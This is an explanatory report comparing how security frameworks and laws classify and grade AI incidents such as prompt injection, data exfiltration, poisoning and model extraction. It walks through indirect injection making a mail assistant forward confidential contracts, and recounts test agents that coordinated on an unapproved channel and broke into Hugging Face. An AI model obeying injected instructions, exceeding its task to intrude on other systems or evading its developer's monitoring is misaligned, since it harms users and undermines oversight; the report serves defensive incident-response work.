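# Classifying AI security incidents: how prompt injection, data exfiltration, model poisoning, extraction and disinformation compare in severity

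## What is an AI incident, and what does its severity measure?

An AI security incident is an event that has harmed, or is actively threatening, an AI system, its data or the people who rely on it. When a security team receives a report of one, it has to decide what kind of incident it is and how serious it is. Security teams were classifying and grading software flaws long before language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it), and most of the vocabulary comes from that older work. But some of the problems are new. A model may act on a stranger's text as if it were an order from its owner. An attacker can tamper with the data a model learns from, or copy the model by asking it enough questions. A model can also produce false or vile text without anyone having broken into anything, which the older vocabulary describes poorly.

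A company might give its staff a mail assistant, a language model that reads each employee's mailbox, summarises messages on request and can send mail in the employee's name. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which has a version inside the mail program Outlook, is a similar real product. In February and March 2026, Microsoft offered invited researchers up to $30,000 for serious flaws in it.

### Events, vulnerabilities, incidents and harm

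*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the incident guide of the US standards agency NIST, defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets. A login is an event, and so is every summary the mail assistant writes. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause, so a power failure counts. The guide takes its definition of "incident" from a 2014 US statute, which covers any occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. An occurrence is also an incident if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law, security policies and procedures, or acceptable-use policies.

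The word "imminently" extends the definition to harm that hasn't happened yet. In one of their examples, an attacker obtains administrator credentials at a software provider and so puts the customers' data at risk, which counts as an incident even if nobody has copied a file. The clause about policies is wider still. If an employee gets the mail assistant to write something that the company's acceptable-use policy forbids, then on a literal reading the company has had a cybersecurity incident, though no data has moved and no outsider was involved.

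A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could use to cause an incident, whether or not anyone has. Suppose the mail assistant cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from text inside an incoming message. That weakness exists from the day the assistant is installed, but the incident starts when somebody sends a message that exploits it. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) likewise distinguishes vulnerability repositories, which describe potential weaknesses, from incident databases, which cover what happened, to whom and with what consequences.

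This matters for severity because the best-known scales, including the two described below, grade vulnerabilities by judging what an attacker could do. It is easy to mistake that grade for the severity of an incident, but what actually happened may be much less serious. For example, an attacker who could have stolen everything in the chief executive's mailbox may have taken only one unimportant email.

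Harm is where the definitions part company. The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, a summary of definitions that the intergovernmental economic organisation developed with a group of AI experts, ties the term "AI incident" to actual harm, and uses "AI hazard" for an event that could lead to harm. Its list of harms runs well beyond computers:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
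- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

So the stolen administrator credentials are an incident under the NIST definition but only a hazard under the OECD's until some harm follows. The AI Incident Database, a large public collection run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, uses a definition between the two. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, it counts an alleged harm or near-harm as an incident and uses "issue" for harm that people only anticipate. The security usage is more practical for a team that has to respond before the damage is done, because it counts an active threat as an incident.

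Even with an agreed definition, incidents are hard to count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) raises the question of when a single AI incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If the same malicious message reaches 400 mailboxes and the assistant acts on it in each, the company can log one severe incident or 400 modest ones. That choice will change its severity statistics considerably.

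### Severity, likelihood and priority

Severity is how bad the consequences are or could be. It is separate from likelihood and from priority, which is how soon to act. The OECD treats risk as a function of both probability and severity. In its example, an explosion at a chemical plant poses a greater risk if the plant is in a densely populated area. The location raises the severity, because the explosion would hurt more people, but doesn't change the probability.

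With the mail assistant, the two can differ sharply. A flaw that lets an outsider read any mailbox in the company is severe even if only a few people know how to exploit it. A bug that garbles the dates in summaries may occur every day and hardly matter, yet an engineer may still fix it first because the fix takes an afternoon.

How far severity and likelihood diverge in ordinary software is fairly well known. According to Risk Based Prioritization's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)*, a practitioners' guide, more than half of the entries in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities have a severity rating of High or Critical, while attackers have exploited only about 5 per cent of all entries. A team that worked through its list by severity alone would therefore spend much of its time on flaws that nobody is attacking. The guide notes that many organisations do this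 anyway, despite repeated advice against it. (The low rate of exploitation doesn't show that the ratings are wrong. They were answers to a different question.)

Severity rightly influences priority. In its classification for online services, Microsoft promises always to prioritize Important and Critical issues, its two highest grades.

In practice, severity is not always kept separate from likelihood. Microsoft also considers "the ease of exploitation" when it grades reports about its own AI products under its *Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems*. In a May 2026 statement, Microsoft (2026) kept its grading criteria unchanged as flaws were being discovered on a growing scale, and described severity as resting on "real-world impact and exploitability". Exploitability is closely related to likelihood but not quite the same, since an easy attack may interest nobody.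 There is a reasonable case for including it, because an attack that needs no help from the victim can reach far more victims, which makes the worst plausible outcome worse. However, a single rating such as "Critical" then combines damage with ease of exploitation, and a reader who sees only the rating cannot tell how much each contributed.

### Confidentiality, integrity, availability, and the inputs to CVSS

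Security practitioners traditionally sort consequences into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the data, and it is lost when the mail assistant forwards a contract to a stranger. Integrity means that nobody alters data or systems without authority, and it is lost when an attacker gets the assistant to send a false payment instruction under an employee's name. Availability means that the system works when people need it. One attack can compromise more than one of these. In an example from Nelson and colleagues, ransomware locks an organisation out of its computers while the attacker also copies the files.

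The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, builds on these headings. It is the standard way of giving a software vulnerability a severity score from 0 to 10, and NIST's *NVD CVSS v4.0 Official Support* dates the release of version 4.0 to 1 November 2023. An analyst who scores a flaw fills in two groups of values, which Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*, a guide from a security company, sets out. The first group describes how someone would carry out the attack:

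- where the attacker has to be: anywhere on the network, on an adjacent one, logged in locally, or physically present
- how complex the attack is
- whether it depends on particular conditions in the target
- what privileges the attacker needs beforehand
- whether a user has to do anything, and if so whether passively or actively

The second group rates the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability as High, Low or None. The analyst rates each one twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any other system the attack affects. According to *CVSS V4.0*, by Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), the designers split the old complexity measure in two for this version, and they also dropped some optional measures to lower final scores, because many basic scores had been too high.

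Much of this fits the mail assistant. An attacker can send mail from anywhere without an account at the company, and the employee may only need to ask for a summary. The separate entry for other systems also helps, since an assistant that can send mail can affect other people's mailboxes. But none of the inputs covers whether a paragraph is false, hateful, or dangerous to someone who acts on it. If the assistant produces such a paragraph for the person who requested it, and no data leaks or changes, an analyst has very little to enter.

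### Five kinds of incident, and the jailbreak

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. It is indirect when the text arrives in a document, email or web page that the model reads. A mail assistant is inherently exposed to indirect injection because it reads a mailbox that strangers can write to. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, an August 2023 announcement, counts the ability to insert text into a model's input as a vulnerability only if the text can substantially change what the model does.

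Data exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data out of a system. It occurs when an AI assistant forwards a contract to a stranger, and also when a thief guesses an employee's password and takes the same contract without using the AI.

Model poisoning is tampering with a model's training data, code or settings so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. If the company trains its assistant further on old mail, an attacker who can plant messages there might teach it to describe one supplier's invoices as safe. This definition is broader than the one Microsoft used in 2023, which called tampering with training data "data poisoning" and kept "model poisoning" for tampering with the model's architecture, training code or settings.

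Model extraction, or model stealing, is copying a model's behaviour or its weights (the numbers set during training) by querying it. An early Microsoft guide to threats against machine learning (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) described it as recreating a model by "legitimately querying it", so the attacker may not need to break into anything. Somebody who downloads the weights from a badly configured storage account has also taken the model, but Microsoft classifies that as ordinary information disclosure.

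Disinformation is false content that someone spreads with intent to deceive, while misinformation is any false content, regardless of intent. An employee who has an AI assistant write and send a thousand invented customer testimonials has produced disinformation, even though the assistant worked as designed.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety rules forbid. The user is the attacker, whereas in an indirect prompt injection the user is usually the victim.

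The five categories are different sorts of thing. Prompt injection is a method, exfiltration is an outcome, poisoning and extraction are attacks on the model itself, and disinformation is a kind of content or a way of using it. One incident can therefore belong to more than one category. When a stranger's message causes a company's mail assistant to forward a contract, the company has suffered both a prompt injection and a data exfiltration. A method takes most of its severity from the outcomes it makes possible, so readers should be suspicious of a bare ranking of the five. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* finds a similar split in the main schemes for sorting AI incidents, some of which classify why an incident occurred and others what harm it caused.

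### A sample scale: Microsoft's classification

Microsoft's classification is a useful example because it is public, covers several of these kinds of incident, and grades each flaw it lists. The company introduced it in August 2023 as an extension of its "bug bar", the scale it already used to grade ordinary software flaws. Microsoft described the classification then as having three groups.

Inference manipulation covers attacks that change a model's response to individual requests without changing the model itself. It includes prompt injection, which Microsoft preferred to call "command injection" in 2023, and small alterations to a valid input that make the model give a wrong answer. The severity grade depends on the security impact in the particular product. Model manipulation covered poisoning, meaning attacks during training. Its grade depended on how people used the affected model,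 and the tampering had to have a demonstrable effect on the finished model.

In inferential information disclosure, an attacker uses a model to infer information about its training data, its weights and design, or other people's inputs. This category includes model extraction. Severity depends on the sensitivity of the information, which Microsoft classifies as Highly Confidential, Confidential, General or Public. A finding counts only if the attacker can infer the information with sufficient confidence or accuracy.

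Microsoft uses four severity grades: Critical, Important, Moderate and Low. It assigns a grade to each row of its table. For example, a prompt injection that steals another user's data ranks higher if the victim doesn't have to click on anything. Microsoft also defines the grades for software in general, and Tripwire's *Understanding Microsoft's CVSS v3.1 Ratings and Severity Scores* quotes some of these definitions. Moderate means that circumstances such as a login requirement significantly mitigate the impact. Low means that the affected component's characteristics comprehensively mitigate it.

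Microsoft has removed model manipulation from the classification since its launch. As of June 2026, the published version has only two groups, inference manipulation and inferential information disclosure. The revision history of Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which pays researchers for reporting flaws, helps date the change. On 16 September 2025, the company removed model manipulation from the program's table of awards to match the classification. The entry gives no other reason. Microsoft may still consider poisoning harmful, since the older bug bar still applies and in 2023 the company cited direct changes to a model's stored weights as an example of ordinary tampering. It is less clear whether planted training data would also count as tampering. Microsoft reserves the right to classify anything the tables omit at its discretion.

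A smaller change concerns the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. In 2023 Microsoft listed system prompt extraction among its new types of vulnerability. It now states that this is not a vulnerability. The company changed its view of what deserves protection, so the same weakness in the same product can no longer receive a severity grade.

Microsoft lists content issues in a separate table of eleven categories, including hate speech, self-harm, election integrity and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The category closest to disinformation is "Information Integrity", which covers false, misleading or incomplete content created to deceive or to manipulate public understanding. Microsoft gives none of these categories a severity. At this stage it decides only whether a report is in scope for investigation, based on factors such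 as the depth of the model's response and how available the information already was. Its bounty program does not typically pay for content issues, or for prompt injections that affect only the person who wrote them. Most jailbreaks seem to fall under one or both of those exclusions, since they produce text shown to the user who sought it.

Microsoft's scale covers the five kinds of incident unevenly. It grades prompt injection and model extraction. Among the AI-specific entries, exfiltration appears mainly as a consequence that raises the grade of an injection. The scale no longer has rows for poisoning. Disinformation has a category but gets only a yes or no instead of a grade, so the scale doesn't show whether it is worse than model theft.

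## How do security teams and regulators sort AI incidents?

Microsoft assigns its grades to rows in a table, so a team has to choose a row before it can find the grade. Other organisations have their own tables, based on different principles. Researchers who study attacks on AI sort them by technique and by the attacker's goal. Incident responders care more about which part of the system failed, because someone has to repair it. Legislators mostly focus on who or what was harmed. A team may have to use all three approaches, and each can classify the same incident differently.

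### Sorting by attack and goal

Besides its incident guide, NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, sort attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. For generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, they list four goals:

- availability breakdown, which means stopping other people from getting timely use of the system
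- integrity violation, which means making the system misperform and produce what the attacker wants
- privacy compromise, which means getting at restricted information, such as training data, a model's weights or the documents it can read
- misuse enablement, which means getting round the restrictions that the system's owner placed on its output

Availability, integrity and privacy are close to the traditional security headings, with privacy replacing confidentiality. NIST adds misuse enablement for generative AI, and this category includes jailbreaks. It calls a jailbreak a specific kind of direct prompting attack, meaning an attack by the system's main user. NIST doesn't divide misuse by subject, because the same techniques tend to defeat a model's restrictions whatever the user wants.

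The taxonomy also sorts attacks by the access an attacker has. An attacker who can insert or alter training examples can poison the data. One who can only send questions to a model can still attempt direct prompt injection or model extraction. Indirect prompt injection requires "resource control", the taxonomy's term for the ability to change a document or web page that the model will read. An attacker who can change the model's parameters can poison the model or retrain it until it no longer refuses anything.

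The taxonomy lists a technique under every goal it can serve. Indirect prompt injection appears under availability, integrity and privacy, because a planted instruction might make a model run a long, pointless task, misreport a source, or send private data to a stranger. Each technique and each goal has its own code. Indirect prompt injection is NISTAML.015 wherever it appears, and privacy compromise is NISTAML.03.

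Three of this report's five kinds of incident have obvious places here. Prompt injection and poisoning are techniques, and model extraction comes under privacy, since a model's weights and design are restricted information. Several of the privacy attacks achieve data exfiltration, so it has no single entry. Disinformation fits worst. An attacker who hijacks a chatbot to mislead its users commits an integrity violation, but a person who asks a model for a hundred false news stories has attacked the system only if they had to get round a restriction.

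The taxonomy was not designed for the first hour of an incident. A responder can see that mail went to an unknown address but may never find out what the attacker wanted. Vassilev and colleagues also leave out failures that involve no adversary, such as inaccuracy, and do not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept.

### Sorting by the part affected

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), a guide for defenders from the Coalition for Secure AI, divides incidents into five domains. The coalition is an industry group that works under the standards body OASIS Open.

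| Domain | Incident types |
|---|---|
| Data | Poisoned training data; leaks of sensitive data; tampering with inputs |
| Model | Theft or extraction; recovery of private training data from a model's answers; hidden backdoors; small alterations that fool the model |
| Deployment | Direct and indirect prompt injection; jailbreaking; harmful output from harmless prompts; agents that take unexpected actions |
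| Infrastructure | Unauthorised access; overloading of a service; attacks on software libraries |
| User interaction | Use of AI to write malware or phishing messages; forced misleading output; exploitation of a model's errors; regional or cultural bias |

Sorting incidents by domain is practical because the domain shows fairly directly who will have to respond. If someone has contaminated a dataset, the engineers who maintain it need to know, whatever the attacker intended.

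The boundaries between domains are less clear than the table suggests. The coalition says it bases them on both "the attack vector and impact area", but these can place the same incident in different domains. In two of its examples, a car misreads a road sign. The coalition classes this as a data incident when someone alters the sensor data, but as a model incident when someone sticks tape on an 85 mph sign and the car reads it as 35. A responder who knows only that the car misread a sign could reasonably choose either domain.

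Prompt injection and jailbreaking both fall under deployment, and their definitions overlap. In the framework, prompt injection can be a way "to bypass safeguards", while jailbreaking is a way to circumvent a model's safety measures. There is a case for grouping them for monitoring, since both happen in a running product and the same checks on incoming text may detect either. But the grouping is bad for statistics, because a company that counts only "deployment incidents" will count an outsider stealing an employee's email the same way as an employee getting a chatbot to write an obscene poem.

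The framework's executive summary complicates matters by using a different set of four groups:

- performance and robustness failures
- security vulnerabilities
- ethics, fairness and bias incidents
- misuse and abuse

The summary's four groups divide incidents differently from the main text's five domains. Poisoned data and stolen models, for example, share a group in the summary but are in separate domains in the main text. None of the four groups includes prompt injection by name. The nearest entry is "adversarial evasion", meaning crafted inputs that get past filters or controls, which is listed with the performance failures, next to model drift (gradual loss of accuracy). Disinformation has its own entry in the summary, under misuse and abuse, while the closest match in the five domains is an entry on exploiting a model's errors to spread misinformation.

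This drafting flaw could cause confusion because the coalition's reading guide directs heads of security to the executive summary and incident responders to the chapter with the five domains. A responder could log a "deployment incident" when their manager's list has no such category. An organisation that adopts the framework should probably pick one list, and the five domains are the better choice because the framework's triage procedure uses them.

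### From a report to a priority

Triage is the quick first assessment of a reported incident. The Coalition for Secure AI has responders confirm that a security incident has occurred, classify it under the five domains, assess the impact and then assign a priority. For example, if an employee complains that the company's mail assistant sent a message she didn't ask for, responders would first check whether a security incident had occurred.

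Confirming the incident is harder than with ordinary software. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *When the Playbook Breaks*, a guide by security consultants at Deloitte Italy, point out that when a chatbot reveals another user's data, the network records an ordinary successful request. Nor can a responder settle the matter by trying the suspicious text again, since the same malicious prompt may work in one session and fail in the next. Investigators have to reconstruct what happened from records of the prompts, the outputs, the tools the model used and the identity of whoever was using it. If the company didn't keep those records, it may never get past this step. (Keeping them is awkward too, because prompts are full of personal and confidential information.)

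If the records show that a stranger's message caused the assistant to send the mail, the responder classifies the incident as an indirect prompt injection in the deployment domain. The responder also identifies the affected components, which probably include the assistant and its connection to the mailbox. The underlying model may be unchanged.

To assess the impact, the team estimates how far the compromise spread, which people and data it affected, and what it means for the business. Meghnagi and colleagues want the assessment to cover both what the model did and what the attacker could have reached, including the documents the assistant could retrieve, the tools it could use and any other systems that relied on its output. This is sensible in the first hours, because a list of permissions is quicker to compile than a list of stolen files and puts an upper limit on the damage. But it is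 inadequate as a final answer, and the record should eventually include what the attacker took.

Meghnagi and colleagues also describe a method from an OWASP guide to incident response. A team rates five sorts of impact from 1 (low) to 4 (critical):

- the AI's performance
- the integrity and confidentiality of data and intellectual property
- availability
- reputation and finance
- the effort of putting things right

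The incident's severity is the highest of the five. The type of attack doesn't affect it, so a poisoning and a prompt injection with the same effects get the same rating.

The coalition bases priority on impact. At this stage the team also notifies whoever needs to know and calls in specialists. Impact is an incomplete basis for priority, since a leak that is still running needs attention before an equally large one that ended last month. The coalition's sample procedure for detecting poisoned training data has separate fields for priority, severity and impact, set to 2, 75 and 60, but these values were preset in the procedure before there was any incident to assess.

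### Sorting by consequence

The coalition's executive summary adds "regulatory exposure" to the things a team should consider in triage. At that point the technique matters much less. Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
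- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report these incidents. High-risk systems include those used for recruitment, credit scoring and border control, and those that serve as safety components in machinery. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, a provider must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, within 10 days if it may have caused a death, and within two days if it is a widespread infringement. The Act also applies the two-day limit to disruption of critical infrastructure.

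The definition covers only events that have led to harm, whereas Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also include events that could have caused harm. The definition is closer to the OECD's, and the European Commission aims to align its draft guidance on Article 73, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), with the OECD's framework where possible. In sectors with equivalent reporting rules, such as critical infrastructure, the draft would limit Article 73 to violations of fundamental rights and leave all other incidents to the sector's own reporting channel.

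In practice, the duty has not started yet. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the high-risk rules. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the rules for uses listed in the Act's Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, named incident reporting among the duties that legislators planned to delay.

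The timing of Article 73 is a little untidy. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* ties the new dates to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. But Section 1 determines which systems are high-risk, and until it applies, Article 73 covers hardly anything. So 2 December 2027 is the sensible date to plan for. Meghnagi and colleagues, who published in mid-August 2026, seem to have missed the delay, since they still present Article 73 as part of a framework that becomes operational this year. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply will come under them only after a substantial modification, but systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030.

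Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty under Article 55. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models apply from 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026. Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice or show compliance in another way. Under the code, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the deadline for a first report depends on what the model's involvement led to.

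| Consequence | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to require a report. The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the planned response. The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It can provide a root cause analysis and any related pattern of near misses (cases where a serious incident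 could have happened but didn't) later.

The reporting deadlines shouldn't be read as a severity scale, although Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises them as depending on the severity of the incident. A provider has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death, and it would be strange to conclude that the breach is worse. The deadlines more plausibly reflect urgency, since an intrusion or a power failure may still be spreading while the authorities wait for the report.

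California's law is narrower. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that only very large models reach. As enacted, it defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
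- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack by an unsupervised model that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour

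The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Deception of the developer is the only entry that doesn't require harm. Stealing a model's weights from secure storage is probably a reportable incident under the European code as soon as it happens, but California's entry for stolen weights requires a report only if somebody dies or is hurt.

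None of these definitions mentions prompt injection, poisoning or disinformation. The table below is a reading of their wording and not of any ruling.

| Kind of incident | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EU code, general-purpose models | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Only through a listed harm | If it leads to a serious cybersecurity breach or another listed harm | Only through death, injury or catastrophe |
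| Data exfiltration | Arguably, if a leak of personal data infringes fundamental rights | Yes, if the breach is serious | Not by itself |
| Model poisoning | Only through a listed harm | Probably, if the attacker broke into the developer's systems; unclear for planted training data | Tampering with weights, if death or injury results |
| Model extraction | Very unlikely | Theft of stored weights, yes; copying by queries, probably not | Theft of weights, if death or injury results |
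| Disinformation | Only through a listed harm | Only through a listed harm | Very unlikely |

The code treats harmful manipulation as one of the systemic risks that a provider must assess in advance, but a manipulative campaign isn't necessarily a reportable incident. Someone would have to show that the model's involvement led to one of the listed consequences, which is difficult when the harm is what people came to believe.

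### One leaked contract, several labels

Suppose again that a stranger's message causes the company's mail assistant to forward a confidential contract, this time with a list of customers attached.

Vassilev and colleagues describe almost exactly this attack. They classify it as an indirect prompt injection carried out through resource control, and its goal as a privacy compromise, specifically the compromise of a connected resource (the mailbox).

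Under the five domains, the incident is both an indirect prompt injection (deployment) and a leak of sensitive data (data), and the framework has no rule for choosing between them. In the executive summary's four groups, the closest label is adversarial evasion, and few people would guess that the leak counts as a performance failure.

The AI laws would probably not apply to the company. An ordinary mail assistant isn't a high-risk system, so Article 73 would not cover it even after December 2027. Under the code, any duty would fall on the model's provider, and only if the breach was serious and the provider knew its model was involved. SB 53 is irrelevant unless someone is physically harmed.

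Older laws are more demanding. The customer list contains personal data, so if the company is in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation normally gives it 72 hours to notify the authorities, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The same rule applies whether the data leaked through an AI assistant or a lost laptop. The Coalition for Secure AI also lists breach notification laws in all 50 US states and separate rules for health, finance and critical infrastructure, and recommends taking legal advice. Meghnagi and colleagues suggest working out in advance which of these regimes could apply to each AI system, which is much easier than doing so under a deadline.

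So a team has good reason to record method and outcome as separate labels. In this case, the method is indirect prompt injection and the outcome is exfiltration of personal and commercial data. Engineers need the method to work out how to stop the attack. In the coalition's sample procedure for prompt injection, the response depends on where the malicious text came from. The team suspends the session if a user typed it, filters the retrieved material if it came from a web page, or disables the agent if it was in the agent's configuration. The company's lawyers, who can do very little with that information, need to know whose data left, as do the people who rate the leak's severity.

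The two labels may also change at different times. On the first morning, the team may know that an injection occurred but not whether any data got out. If it later discovers the forwarded contract, it can update the outcome label and keep the method label. A team with a single label would have to change "prompt injection" to "data exfiltration", and the injection would disappear from its statistics.

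Using two labels also helps the company judge how dangerous injections are. With one label per incident, it can't tell what proportion of its injections led to leaks, or what proportion of its leaks began with an injection. It can calculate both if it uses two labels and also records the injections that led to nothing.

The NIST codes are one possible vocabulary for the method. Meghnagi and colleagues suggest MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, and OWASP's Top 10, a ranked list of risks in applications built on language models. Outcomes could use three headings, confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a fourth for harm caused by content. Without the fourth, the outcome would be blank for a disinformation case that involved no break-in.

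### An intrusion with no outside attacker

All of these schemes work best when an outsider attacks an AI system, but in July 2026 AI systems were the attackers. OpenAI was testing the cyber capabilities of its agents (models that can take a series of actions by themselves), and between 11 and 13 July some of them broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and later published the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

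METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages on an unapproved board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They appeared to be trying mainly to understand how the test would score them.

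Hugging Face clearly had an incident under the definition in NIST's incident guide, whoever was responsible, because someone or something got into its systems without authority. In the coalition's framework, it is unauthorised access in the infrastructure domain.

OpenAI's side is harder to classify. NIST's attack taxonomy covers adversaries who attack AI systems, but here the AI system was the intruder and the target was another company. No hostile outsider had hijacked the agents. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that cause failures without adversarial use, so the agents' own behaviour is arguably outside the taxonomy. A team could still use its terms to describe what happened to Hugging Face, but that description would omit the most important fact, that the intruder was an AI system.

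The five domains include "rogue agentic AI", meaning agents that take unexpected actions. This entry falls under deployment, although OpenAI's agents were still being tested. The framework's example is an agent that closes a curtain when the user says "thanks". The same label therefore covers closing a curtain and an intrusion involving hundreds of agents, so a category may indicate little about an incident's severity.

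Meghnagi and colleagues' definition has a different problem. They define an AI security incident as a compromise through AI-specific attacks that traditional security systems can't identify. Their examples include the deployment of rogue agents, but agents can break into a company by conventional means, and traditional tools may detect them. It seems odd for the classification to depend on how good the victim's security tools are.

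Article 73 would not have applied, even without the delay, because agents in an internal test are not a high-risk system on the European market. The code of practice fits much better. It lists cyberattacks among the serious breaches that a model's involvement can lead to, and it covers a model's whole life cycle, which seems to include testing. It also counts AI models among possible "insider threats", with disgruntled employees and industrial spies. OpenAI has signed the code. If the code applied to the models involved, the five-day period for a first report would have started no later than 20 July, when OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, and the report would have been due by 25 July.

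Based on what METR and OpenAI reported, the intrusion didn't reach SB 53's thresholds for death, injury or catastrophic damage, so whether it qualifies as an incident under the law depends on the provision about deception. By communicating through an unapproved channel, the agents may have evaded their developer's controls, and a test of cyber skills isn't obviously covered by the exception for tests "designed to elicit" deception. But a regulator would still have to decide that the agents had used deceptive techniques against OpenAI and that this materially increased the risk of catastrophe, and reasonable people could disagree on both points.

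A record of only the method and outcome would also leave out who or what carried out the attack. For the Hugging Face attack, it would list an intrusion and unauthorised access, which could equally describe an attack by a criminal group. Teams could add a third label for the actor, such as outsider, user, employee or AI system acting without instructions. They would often have to enter "unknown" at first, as in this case, where Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

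## What makes a prompt injection or data exfiltration severe?

A team that records the method (prompt injection) and the outcome (data exfiltration) separately needs different evidence to rate each one. The potential severity of an injection depends on what the AI system can access and do. The severity of a leak depends on what data left the company, whose data it was and whether anyone can undo the loss.

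### Why a model follows a stranger's instructions

An ordinary mail program does little with the body of a message except display it, so a sender can't give the program orders there. A language model, however, receives the operator's standing instructions, the employee's request and the text of her incoming mail as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of words that it processes. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that models can't reliably judge how much weight to give an instruction based on its source.

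Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Willison wrote in June 2025 that nobody yet knew a method that prevented prompt injection every time.

The weakness has persisted. In July 2026, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four ways within ten days, all because of the same flaw. Security researchers at Salt Labs tested Manus, an AI agent that can read its owner's Gmail. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Manus recognised a malicious instruction in a test message and warned the owner. But the researchers concluded that Manus had been trying to follow the instruction until a separate security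 check interrupted it. When they disguised the instruction, Manus ran their code before it gave a warning. The developers have since fixed that particular vulnerability.

Companies also sell filters that try to detect such instructions, and they often claim to catch about 95 per cent of attacks, which Willison considers a failing grade in web security. If a filter has a 95 per cent chance of stopping each attempt, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 20 messages has about a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95^20). Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide.

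A filter like this makes a successful injection less likely but not less severe, since a message that gets through can do as much damage as before. To reduce the severity, the company has to limit what the assistant can access.

### From injected text to stolen data

In Willison's account, an attacker can steal data through an AI system that combines three things, which he calls the lethal trifecta:

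- untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker can control
- access to private data
- a way to send information out, to somewhere the attacker can collect it

The company's mail assistant has all three. A stranger can write to the employee, the assistant can read her other mail, and it can send messages. If the assistant treats a sentence in the stranger's message as an instruction, it can search the mailbox for a contract and forward it. The assistant legitimately searches and forwards mail every day, so the attack needs no cracked password or malicious program.

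Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Willison lists 14 AI products and features in which researchers demonstrated this kind of attack between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google's NotebookLM. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data could be sent out. After such a fix, the model may still follow injected instructions, but the injection is much less severe because the attacker can't collect the data the model finds.

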